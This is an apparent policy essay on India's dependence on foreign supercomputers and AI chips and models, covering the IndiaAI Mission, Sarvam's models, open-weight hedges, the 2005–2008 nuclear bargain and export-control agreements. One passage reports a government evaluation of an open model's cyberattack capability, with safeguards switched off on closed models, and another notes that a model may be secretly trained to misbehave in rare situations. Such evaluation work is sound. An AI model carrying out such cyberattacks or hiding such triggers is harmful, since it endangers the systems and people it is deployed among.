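India's weather forecasters have continued to buy supercomputers from abroad. The earth sciences ministry bought two Cray systems that were the country's largest computing resource when installed, according to StorageNewsletter, and one went to the forecasting centre that had received the X-MP/14. A French company supplied their replacements in 2024.

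### Whether denial delayed India or spurred it on

People who watched the Bangalore sale collapse drew opposite lessons from it. Cray's trade director, Lisa Kjaer, told Auerbach that the government had in effect created a competitor for her company. Gary Milhollin, who ran a campaign group against nuclear proliferation, said, "The fact that India had to develop its own supercomputer vindicates our policy." He compared the policy to refusing an assault rifle to someone who can make a pistol. Goodman and colleagues similarly argued that the supplier gains if a country has to spend more money, effort and time getting the technology, even if it succeeds in the end.

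By that standard the controls sometimes succeeded. They delayed the cryogenic engine for many years and kept India's military engineers off the weather centre's Cray. It is less clear that they made anyone safer. A Los Alamos report of 1990, which Siddhartha cites, concluded that nobody needs a supercomputer to design a nuclear weapon, and India tested five devices in 1998. The US Department of Energy thought faster computers could help India after the tests, because India now had test data to feed into them. But an American company, Digital Equipment, had already shipped a supercomputer to the institute in Bangalore in 1996, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

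Goswami's case for the benefits of denial is weakest on supercomputers. He dates the restrictions to the sanctions of 1998, but India had responded quickly to milder restrictions in 1988–91. By the time of the 1998 nuclear tests, C-DAC was already ten years old and had recently unveiled the PARAM 10000. He also presents the National Supercomputing Mission of 2015 partly as India's answer to the sanctions, but it began when India could buy Cray supercomputers again.

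The earlier episode supports him better. Patnaik, who knew the project well, says the delays over the Cray were a main reason for it. Denial also seems to have protected the Indian effort. When the Crays returned, C-DAC lost several key engineers to Silicon Graphics, which by then owned Cray, and the former C-DAC scientist C. K. Raju warned that laboratories with a Cray would neglect their own machines. Without the denial, India might still have built parallel computers, since the Bangalore laboratory was already doing so, but probably fewer and with less money.

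No one knows what India would have achieved with open access. It might have been content to buy foreign technology rather than develop its own, or it might have learned faster by working with the best equipment. The nuclear case gives some indication. After restrictions were partly lifted, imported uranium quickly raised the output of reactors that India had already built, which suggests that isolation had reduced India's electricity supply as well as demanding extra effort.

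The usual list of successes is also a biased sample, and a government that studied only those would expect too much from indigenous development. Indians often retell the stories of PARAM and the cryogenic engine, but seldom those of projects that failed. India began developing a jet engine called Kaveri in the 1980s to power its own fighter aircraft, but the engine never powered the fighter, which flies with American engines. A state-owned chip factory near Chandigarh burned down in 1989 and never caught up with the leading makers, which is one reason why India's supercomputers still depend on foreign processors.

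Goswami and Ramana disagree less about the facts of the nuclear programme than about how to judge it. Goswami considers whether denial stopped India, which it did not, since India ended up with weapons, its own reactor line and most of the fuel cycle. Ramana considers how much electricity the programme delivered for the money and the promises, which was very little. A few working devices may be enough for a weapons programme, but electricity and computing are useful in proportion to how much of them a country has. Ramana's measure is therefore more relevant to a middle power that wants AI across its economy.

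## India's choice in AI: own models, foreign models and open models

India can buy advanced AI chips today without a licence, and its companies rent American models on much the same terms as other foreign customers. But the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly some of this access could end. An Indian bank or ministry can rent a closed foreign model, use one that an Indian company has trained, or download a foreign open-weight model and run it in India. All three options rely on foreign technology, but they differ in how much would keep working if foreign access were cut off.

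### What each layer depends on

Nvidia supplies most of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, in India's national programme. AMD and Intel supply others, according to Business Today, and all three companies are American. GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country", according to the Indian government's Digital India website. India has approved ten semiconductor plants, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026), but the largest, a Tata factory in Gujarat, will make older kinds of chip. If Washington stopped sales, no Indian company could replace the supply. GPUs already in India would keep running, although Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Business Today that he could not entirely rule out restrictions imposed through software.

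India looks stronger in data centres. Their capacity grew from 375 megawatts in 2020 to about 1,575 in August 2026, according to Indiablooms' *Minister reveals India's data centre capacity explodes* (2026). Much of the new investment is foreign. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed $80.5 billion between them, and India offers foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, according to ANI's *India Rises as Global Data Centre Hub Amid US, Europe Capacity Crunch* (2026). An American operator would have to obey an American order to stop serving Indian customers, even from data centres in India. An Indian operator that owned its chips, such as Yotta, could keep serving them. Yotta's cloud runs on more than 20,000 recent Nvidia GPUs, according to Nvidia.

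Training software gets less attention than chips and may be almost as hard to replace. Programs use Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists as part of the "compute stack". A cut-off would stop updates and technical support, but installed copies would probably keep working. India would face more difficulty if it had to switch to another maker's chips, because engineers have trained on Nvidia's tools and tuned their programs for them. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told Business Today that such a switch is "slow, costly and operationally risky". According to Just Security, some Indian defence technology firms are already building models that can run on older or domestic chips because they find American licensing unpredictable.

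Access to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could end overnight, and the applications built on them would stop working. Indian companies write many of these applications, and India's IT industry sells them around the world. Its two best-known firms have partnered with American developers, Tata Consultancy Services with OpenAI and Infosys with Anthropic, as activatesignal's *3 Takeaways From the IndiaAI Summit* notes. The consultant Pareekh Jain warned in Business Today that losing access could also damage India's reputation as a place to get AI work done.

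### The IndiaAI Mission

India's main programme for reducing this dependence is the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.3 billion) over five years, nearly half of it for compute.

Private cloud companies buy and run most of the GPUs, and the government pays part of the rent for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By March 2026 these companies had offered 38,231 GPUs through the scheme. PIB, the government's press office, gives the price as 65 rupees an hour, which is less than a dollar, but according to the website veda.ng this price is typical of the weaker chips. In bids the government published in May 2025, the lowest on-demand price for an H100 was 153 rupees an hour.

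Public spending has been slow. According to a parliamentary answer that veda.ng cites, the agency running the Mission had received about 4 billion rupees by 9 February 2026, almost two years after the cabinet's approval. That was under 4 percent of the budget. The number of GPUs could grow much faster than public spending because the cloud companies were paying for them.

The Mission also supports Indian foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. The IT ministry called for proposals in January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and received 67, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. It has since approved 20 models from 12 developers. Twelve are large multimodal models, which handle text and other material such as images or speech, and eight are small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous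 AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Several developers have released models, and others, including Fractal and Tech Mahindra, expect to release theirs over the next year or so.

### Sarvam's models

The best-known of the 12 developers is Sarvam AI in Bengaluru. It reportedly got access to 4,096 H100s for six months, at a cost of 2.47 billion rupees (just under $30 million). The government was to cover 40 percent of the cost and could receive a 1 to 2 percent stake in the company in return.

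Nvidia says it contributed the GPUs, the network connecting them, software libraries and some datasets to the project. Sarvam trained its models from scratch in India, using two Nvidia software frameworks, Megatron-LM and NeMo, and then published the weights. A cut-off therefore could not take away the models India already has, but it would make their successors much harder to train.

Sarvam's computing budget was well below the frontier-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 4,096 of them run for six months at 40 percent of that speed, a fairly typical rate for large training runs, they perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a quarter of the threshold, and Sarvam divided its budget between two models.

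Sarvam announced Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B in February 2026. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the larger model on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) compares the 105B model with other open-weight models of roughly the same size.

| Model | Country of developer | Score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 33 |
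| Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | United States | 22 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 |

Sarvam had improved quickly. Its previous model, adapted from a French one, scored 8. Sarvam 105B uses only about 10 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each piece of text, which makes it cheaper to run than a model of the same size that uses them all. It did better than GLM-4.5-Air on some agent tasks but much worse on hard programming tasks, completing 1.5 percent of them compared with GLM-4.5-Air's 20.5 percent. The index does not measure Indian languages, which are Sarvam's speciality.

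Sarvam released an upgraded version on 22 November 2026. Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* reports that it averaged 73.9 across eight benchmarks in Sarvam's internal tests, compared with 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at less than a fifth of the price. Flash-Lite is Google's budget line, so Sarvam has roughly matched a cheap Google model, not Google's best. An Indian official said in November that some domestic models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not explain how this was measured. The claim may be true of particular tasks, but as a general claim it is hard to reconcile with the April scores, in which a free OpenAI model that was itself behind the frontier scored almost twice as high as Sarvam's.

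In July, Sarvam announced plans for a model with more than a trillion parameters, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

### The official response to June 2026

The June directive drew more statements than decisions from Indian officials. Within three days, the government was reported to be working on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. It had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI plans, and would use the findings to widen the IndiaAI Mission or start a new programme. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* attributes this to an Economic Times report that relied on an unnamed source.

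Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, said later that week that the withdrawal showed that India "will have to become self-reliant in technology development". He also admitted that India was behind in hardware and had no AI chips or platforms of its own, according to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*.

The proposals became more specific in November. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported, citing senior officials, that the government would probably push critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to use Indian models, and might ask some departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. The government had already taken a small step by asking defence bodies to review how they could use the Mission's models.

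India's larger commitments were mostly in place before June, and they rely heavily on American hardware. In February it agreed to host a supercomputer from the Emirati technology group G42, and the two governments formalised the deal in May. According to Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026), the deal combines Emirati money, chips from the American company Cerebras and Indian rules on data. By October, 14 companies had won bids to supply GPUs to the IndiaAI Mission. The chips come from suppliers including Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). India has so far responded to the risk of an American cut-off partly by stocking up on American chips, which is a sensible precaution but does not make it self-reliant.

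### Idle chips and weak demand

Being denied chips is probably not the main obstacle to Indian AI, because India underuses the chips it already has. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, published in October 2026, describes the country's compute as "severely underutilized at home", even at subsidised rates. Investors have announced more than $300 billion of data centre projects in India over the past year, but *Hyperscaler Heaven* expects the country's new data centres to serve mainly foreign cloud companies.

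Figures from the IndiaAI Mission are consistent with this. Early in 2026, cloud companies had committed 33,099 GPUs to the Mission. It had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were using 7,418, according to an official letter that the Economic Times obtained and veda.ng cites. By August the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, or about ten days' use of all 38,231 GPUs. This total probably leaves out the large model developers, since Sarvam's six months of GPU access alone would come to about 18 million GPU-hours.

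Slow administration is partly to blame, along with weak demand, since about four-fifths of the idle GPUs had never reached a user. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to long deployment times, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Users interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) complained about leases of only seven days and unreliable service. One of them, Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm, said that many of the GPUs were better suited to running models than to training large ones. This may explain why Just Security described Indian firms as "starving for compute access" in the same year. A start-up that needs 500 H100s for three months may find none available while thousands of weaker chips sit idle.

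But demand seems weak, especially for training. Users pay around 60 percent of the cost of the GPUs, and many do not earn enough from AI to afford their share. One consultant told Singh that more than 60 percent of the start-ups asking for GPUs wanted to run models on them, and only a small group wanted to train large ones.

This holds back indigenous development even when chips are plentiful. Google and OpenAI sell access to each model and use the income, along with investors' money, to pay for the next one. An Indian developer with few paying customers has to ask for another subsidy, and it learns less about what its model gets wrong. Cloud companies have a similar problem. If a company rents out only 22 percent of its GPUs, the rent from each one has to cover the cost of four or five, so the company will look for customers abroad. The Mission's successful bidders are likely to offer capacity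 to global firms, according to Business Standard.

C-DAC's PARAM computers had customers partly because a Cray was hard to get, but Sarvam has to compete with better foreign models that any Indian can use today. A long cut-off would remove those competitors but seriously harm everyone who relied on them. The preference for Indian models that officials discussed in November would create some demand without a cut-off and could give Indian developers steady customers, but defence departments would have to work with weaker models in the meantime.

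Foreign demand for data centres may also give India bargaining power. The United States needs more data centres than it can build at home, and Rhodium expects New Delhi to ask for reliable access to frontier models in return for its cooperation. Indian states may be less patient, because they have offered data centre operators incentives in exchange for jobs, and Rhodium says the industry cannot create as many as promised. Rhodium also expected Chinese developers to rent spare Indian capacity, but the American rule of November 2026 has since made that much harder.

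### The cost of training at the frontier

Even if India used its GPUs better, it would remain far from the frontier because training frontier models costs so much. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget would pay for about one such run, but not for the GPU cluster needed to do it.

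Woodward and Rogoyski also estimate the cost of more modest options.

| Option | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model to national languages | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Domestic computers to run models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| One frontier training run in late 2027 | $1–3 billion |
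| A cluster of 100,000 GPUs | $3–5 billion |

Frontier models are getting more expensive to train, but matching any given level of performance takes less compute over time. Better methods alone halve the compute needed about every eight months, so after three years a developer would need about a twentieth of the original compute to match a model. If the trend since 2020 continued, the newest frontier run would cost about 43 times as much as one did three years earlier, though shortages of power and capital may slow that growth. A determined country can therefore build roughly what the leaders had a few years before. Such a model may be good enough for translating official forms or summarising court records, but it is much less reassuring in cybersecurity, where an attacker may be using a newer one.

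### Open-weight models as a hedge

A country can also avoid most of the training cost by downloading an open-weight model. The strongest ones in mid-2026 came from China, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch off a downloaded model. If an Indian hospital runs one on its own computers, patients' data stay in the building, and no one abroad can ask for their nationality. The hospital can also adapt the model to its own work and keep using it as long as the hardware lasts.

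Someone still has to supply that hardware. A compressed version of Sarvam's latest model fits on one Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 is about 27 times as large. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes, so a user would need at least 18 H100s just to hold it. India is better equipped to run models than to train them. Its idle GPUs are often suited to this, and enough of them would keep a fallback service going for several years. A long halt in chip sales would still weaken that service as the machines wore out and demand grew.

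Downloading one version does not guarantee access to the next. Moonshot could keep a later model closed, and the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. The United States could also restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, which it was reportedly considering in July 2026. Microsoft, Nvidia and many smaller companies argued publicly for keeping open models available, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing against this in Washington, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Restrictions on American companies could affect an Indian firm that runs Kimi K3 on an American cloud. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computers to run them.

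India's relations with China complicate the choice. Rhodium considers Chinese models attractive for India because India has had difficulty building frontier models from scratch. Just Security, writing mainly about defence technology, finds no desire among Indian firms to turn to Chinese models, though an e-commerce start-up may be more willing to use them than an army would be. Running a Chinese model locally keeps data away from its developer, but engineers cannot easily check whether someone has trained it to behave badly in rare situations.

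The open models that serve as a hedge are also weaker than the closed models they would replace. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One test gave models 41 recent flaws in a web browser component. The best closed models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Another test simulated a company network that took 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 typically reached step 17, while the top American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference. The tests also covered only cyberattacks, and Kimi K3 may be much closer on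 general work.

Indian companies are already using this hedge. Most of the start-ups in Singh's article adapt existing open models. Sarvam now runs a service that hosts other developers' open-weight models on GPUs it obtained without government support. Critics complained that this strayed from its mission of building Indian models. Sarvam's co-founder replied that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country and want fast responses, which foreign providers don't always offer. The complaint would be stronger if the service replaced Sarvam's own research, but any money the service earns may help pay for that research.

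### The case for concentrating on applications

Some Indian analysts would spend less on chips and more on using AI. Basis Point Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* argues that India "cannot win the AI race by owning compute at scale". India spends about 0.6 percent of its national income on research and development, compared with 2.56 percent in China and 3.59 percent in the United States. Money for GPUs therefore competes with money for applied research and for AI in public services, where the article argues each rupee would achieve more. Karandikar also sees deployment at scale as one of India's main advantages, and mentioned government work on applications in health, agriculture and education.

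*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues for spending the money on data instead of compute. Sahdev argues that global competition will make compute cheaper whether or not India subsidises it, and that a GPU is nearly worthless after about eight years. Foreign companies have less reason to collect good text and speech in India's many languages. The Mission allots about 2 billion rupees, roughly 2 percent of its budget, to its datasets platform. Subbarao told Singh that 50,000 H100s would not help a developer with too little Indian-language text to train on. Sahdev's argument about prices is convincing for models with a fixed level of capability, which is what most Indian applications need. It does not apply to frontier models, whose total cost keeps rising even though each calculation gets cheaper.

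The critics worry most about control. Shah argues that India cannot build its digital future on rented intellectual property. An application that depended on Claude Fable 5 alone would have stopped working on 12 June 2026, however well its Indian engineers had built it. Unlike Basis Point Insight, Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would concentrate the subsidised GPUs on a few strong developers, because scale matters so much in frontier models. His plan would probably produce better Indian models than spreading the GPUs thinly, but those models would still need customers.

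Gogia's advice to Indian organisations falls between these positions. He recommends making AI systems easy to move from one model to another and preparing fallbacks for the most important systems. A bank could use an American model every day and regularly test the same system on an open-weight model in an Indian data centre. It would have to pay for the extra testing and for computers that are often idle, and its service would probably get worse if it had to switch.

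Applications could also give Indian developers the customers they lack. A public health service that used AI every day in twenty languages would keep many GPUs in use, and Sarvam and its competitors could bid to supply the models. The government would have to pay for that use every year, whereas so far it has mostly advertised the Mission by the number of GPUs it offers.

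## How India came to join the controls

India can import AI chips without a licence partly because BIS took it off several lists of countries of concern in January 2011. That change was one result of a long bargain with the United States over India's nuclear programme. In ten years, while keeping its nuclear weapons, India went from being under sanctions to being the only country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's permission to buy reactors and fuel.

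### From sanctions to a technology partnership

American law required President Bill Clinton to impose sanctions after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. His administration also put about 200 Indian organisations, counting subsidiaries, on the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that need a licence to receive American goods.

Talks began within weeks. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, met Jaswant Singh 14 times over two and a half years. Talbott wanted India to sign the test ban treaty, stop producing material for weapons, hold back its missile programme and tighten its export controls. India agreed only to tighten its export controls, and kept to the testing moratorium it had already declared. President George W. Bush needed both India and Pakistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he lifted most of the remaining sanctions that month. India had given up very little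 in return, but its main nuclear, missile and space organisations stayed on the Entity List.

In January 2004 India and the United States announced the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, which traded small concessions in stages. India promised stricter export controls and let American officials check how Indian buyers were using licensed goods. This was a change from 1986, when India resisted surprise inspections of its weather computer. In return, the Commerce Department took the headquarters of India's space agency off the Entity List that September and relaxed licensing for the non-nuclear parts of power stations under international safeguards. The exchange did not cover India's weapons programme.

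### The nuclear bargain of 2005–2008

In mid-2005 India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them. The law covers exports, transit, re-export and brokering. It also has a "catch-all" clause, which forbids exporters to sell goods they know are meant for such weapons, even if the goods are on no control list. India conceded little by passing the law, because the UN Security Council had required every country to adopt such controls in April 2004. But the Bush administration could cite the law to Congress.

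Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the main bargain on 18 July 2005. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to persuade other suppliers to change their rules, so that India could buy civilian nuclear technology. Singh promised to separate civilian facilities from military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. India would also continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It did not promise to join the NPT or to limit its arsenal. It agreed to work towards a treaty ending the production of material for weapons, but could keep producing it until such a treaty existed.

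The two sides then had to decide which facilities were civilian. India had 22 power reactors running or under construction, and in March 2006 it agreed to put 14 of them under safeguards by 2014. Six of these were already under safeguards or due to be, because they came from American, Canadian or Russian suppliers. India's new concession was therefore the other eight, which it had built itself.

India kept the other eight reactors closed to inspectors, along with its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Anil Kakodkar, the head of the atomic energy department, had publicly opposed opening the breeders to inspection. India also kept the right to decide whether each future reactor was civilian. But it agreed to shut down CIRUS, the reactor that had produced the plutonium for the 1974 test.

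Congress exempted India from the full-scope safeguards condition in December 2006, but kept a rule that would end nuclear trade if India tested again. The Communist parties backing Singh's government withdrew their support in July 2008 because they thought the deal tied India to Washington. The main opposition party objected that it would limit India's freedom to test. Singh survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256.

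The Nuclear Suppliers Group still had to approve the waiver unanimously. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that wanted firmer conditions, including an end to trade if India tested again. On 5 September 2008 India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test, and the group approved the waiver the next day. The waiver let members sell to India's safeguarded civilian facilities and did not automatically end trade if India tested again. India had also obtained the fuel assurances it had wanted since Tarapur.

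### Why Washington made an exception

There are four common explanations for the bargain: a shared concern about China, India's large market, the nuclear capabilities India retained despite being denied technology, and its record of not passing technology on. Comparing India with the two other nuclear-armed states that never joined the treaty helps to distinguish between these explanations.

Pakistan also had reactors and bombs despite export controls, and it asked for a similar deal, but Washington refused. In 2004 Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Capability was clearly not enough to secure a deal, and a good record may have been necessary. India's record was imperfect but included nothing like Khan's network. Washington imposed sanctions on two retired Indian nuclear officials over Iran in 2004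 and later withdrew them for one.

Israel also had a nuclear capability, and its relations with Washington were far closer than India's. In 2007 it suggested that nuclear suppliers adopt criteria that would have let it trade too, but they did not. India differed from Israel mainly in its market and its usefulness in balancing China.

Concern about China is the best-supported explanation for American policy. In March 2005, four months before the joint statement, American officials said they wanted to help India become a major world power and understood the military implications. India's reactor market also mattered, because France and Russia hoped to sell reactors there and the waiver needed their votes. But the market explains less about American policy, since the United States had gone without Indian reactor orders for thirty years.

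Recent writing on AI describes the same motives. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, attributes the new technology partnership to a shared wish to depend less on China. In this account, Washington also wants India's engineers and market, and India wants American compute.

### Joining the groups

India's first attempt to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) failed in 2015. Italy reportedly objected because India was holding two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen. Italy dropped its objection in 2016, and within two years India had joined the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group.

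China belongs to none of those three, but it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). When India applied in May 2016, China insisted that the group first agree on criteria for all applicants outside the NPT. Some other members also wanted criteria. Pakistan applied the same month, which made it harder to defend an exception for India alone. India's application was still pending when Bhandari reviewed its position after May 2025.

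The main thing India lacks in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is a vote, since the 2008 waiver already lets it buy nuclear goods. In 2011, the group barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT, such as India. India could not block the change, although it had received a supposedly unconditional exemption three years earlier.

The United States kept improving India's status without waiting for the NSG. It named India a Major Defense Partner in 2016, and two years later gave it the licensing status it had normally reserved for members of all four groups. Just Security notes that the White House worded the 2016 step carefully. The United States would "continue to work toward" sharing technology with India as it does with its closest allies. This wording set no date and left India below countries such as Britain and Australia.

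In January 2025 BIS removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the Entity List, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, where India designs its nuclear weapons. In the same week it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put India in the middle tier. India had worked on nuclear and missile controls for twenty years but was still not among the countries trusted with unlimited AI chips.

Other suppliers' rules can also affect a country that belongs to the export-control groups. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment to match American policy towards China, but did not name China as the target. India may therefore need a licence for these goods too, as Bhandari (2023) warned in *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls*.

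### What India did with its access

The 2008 waiver brought India uranium much faster than it brought reactors, partly because a law that India's parliament passed in 2010 discouraged foreign reactor makers.

Most countries make the operator of a nuclear power station solely liable for an accident. India's law also let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the damage. Many Indians wanted this because of the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide factory with an American parent company killed thousands of people. American and French companies would not accept the risk, and fifteen years after the law passed they had not begun building a reactor in India. The only foreign-designed reactors under construction were four more Russian units at Kudankulam.

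Parliament replaced the law in December 2025. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or someone caused the damage deliberately. The new law also opened nuclear power to private Indian companies. It removes the obstacle foreign suppliers complained about most, but the price of their reactors remains a problem.

Trade in other controlled technology has been modest too. American exports to India under individual BIS licences come to less than $200 million a year, according to Bhandari. He thinks the more likely reason is that American companies expect a refusal or a long wait and do not apply, though it could also be that most high-technology goods no longer need a licence. Just Security has since reported that BIS lost a fifth of its employees in a year, and that approvals which once took weeks were taking months.

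### Whether the exemption weakened the rules

Critics of the bargain objected that India had stayed outside the NPT, built the bomb and then received the trade that other countries had given up the bomb to get. A country considering its own programme might conclude that suppliers would accept it if it held out long enough.

They also argued that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. The bargain did nothing to stop this growth, though India might have built as many warheads without imports, since a weapons programme needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations.

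The effect of India's exemption on Pakistan is easier to trace. China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, although NSG rules forbade new sales to a country without full-scope safeguards. China formally argued that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered the reactors, but Chinese officials and scholars also pointed to India's exemption. From 2009 Pakistan blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and gave the Indian deal as one of its reasons.

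Defenders of the deal replied that the old policy had already failed. India was not going to disarm, so suppliers could either get inspectors into 14 of its reactors or leave most of its reactors uninspected. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), supported the deal for this reason. India also had not broken any promise under the NPT, because it had never signed the treaty.

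No member left the treaty in the decade after the waiver, although this was what critics had feared most. Few countries could have copied India, since they would have had to endure decades of restricted trade and then hope that the United States would need them. But the waiver damaged the group's claim to apply one rule to everyone. After 2008, China could treat its own exception as the same kind of politics, and the United States could say little in reply.

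### India's own control list

India is now a supplier as well as a buyer. It exports about $2.4 billion of defence equipment a year. Its export control list, SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies), covers nuclear items, munitions and dual-use technology, including software. India added a broad category for electronics, computers and similar goods in 2017, a few months before it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement.

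SCOMET follows the international groups' lists, which do not single out particular countries, whereas American policy increasingly does. According to Bhandari, Washington now also uses controls to keep its technology a generation or two ahead of its rivals and to respond to human rights abuses, while the international groups mainly try to stop weapons from spreading. The AI chip rules belong to this newer kind of control. No international group has adopted them, so India's promise to follow the groups' lists does not commit it to enforcing them. An Indian company that resells restricted Nvidia chips to a Chinese buyer may therefore break American law without breaking Indian law.

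Russia has been the main source of friction. According to Indian trade data, exports of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia grew by about 50,000 percent between 2022–23 and 2023–24. Growth that large implies a very low starting point, and research cited by Bhandari suggests that India was mostly a transit route for goods sold by others. Microchips have also reportedly reached Russia through India.

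When Washington imposed sanctions on Indian companies over this trade, the Indian government held that they had broken no Indian or international rule. People Bhandari consulted said many of these companies did not know American law. If India followed American rules, it would lose business in Russia and Iran, but its companies would be safer from sanctions.

India has made some adjustments. In 2024 it introduced a scheme under which exporters can report their own violations and may receive a lighter penalty. The scheme also covers goods not on the SCOMET list that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. India and the United States set up a Strategic Trade Dialogue in 2023 to work on export controls, but its future became uncertain after the US administration changed. Bhandari finds it hard to imagine India rewriting SCOMET to match American law.

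### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the nearest counterpart in AI to the nuclear bargain. The United States launched it in December 2025, and India was not in the first group of countries, as NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* notes. Relations between the United States and India were poor. American tariffs on Indian goods had reached 50 percent, and many Indians resented President Trump's involvement in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025. In January 2026 the American ambassador said that India would receive an invitation, and it joined on 20 February, at the end of its AI summit.

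India has since accepted three texts. The first is the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*. The second is the AI Opportunity Partnership, a bilateral statement with the United States, which IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* quotes at length. The third is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, and Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes its contents.

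| Text | What India agreed to | What it offers on access |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | Cooperate in protecting sensitive technology and reduce excessive dependence on any supplier | Signatories "will endeavor to provide access" to the full range of AI technology for trusted partners |
| AI Opportunity Partnership | Adopt regulation that favours innovation and investment | The two governments intend to cooperate on access to compute and processors |
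| San Francisco Declaration | Work with the others to safeguard sensitive technology and infrastructure, and enforce national protections more strongly | Mutually beneficial access is important |

None of these texts promises India access to chips or models. The founding declaration mentions frontier models only in a list of areas where the signatories encourage partnership. "Endeavor" commits a government only to trying, and nobody has defined a "trusted partner". In June 2026, four months after India signed, the US government cut off all foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. It also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

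India's obligations are just as loose. The San Francisco Declaration creates no treaty-like duties, and its signatories will decide on any specific measures later, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Makhana Mornings reports that the declaration bans no suppliers and does not name China. India can therefore take part without giving up its preference for rules that apply to all countries.

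The text could still lead to demands on India. It defines sensitive technology to include anything that would create "undue economic leverage" if a hostile actor acquired it, and AI chips would easily qualify. If one of the five proposed working groups agreed on common checks for resold chips, American officials could ask India to carry them out. India would then be enforcing something close to the American rules that it has kept out of SCOMET.

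The promise about regulation may matter sooner. In the bilateral statement, India agreed that a significant risk for the free world was "not the advancement of AI, but the failure to lead it". If India later wanted strict safety rules for AI developers, American companies would probably remind it of that sentence. At the Pax Silica summit in June, 35 countries signed a similar joint statement, according to *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026), so signing it is unlikely to have given India much special standing.

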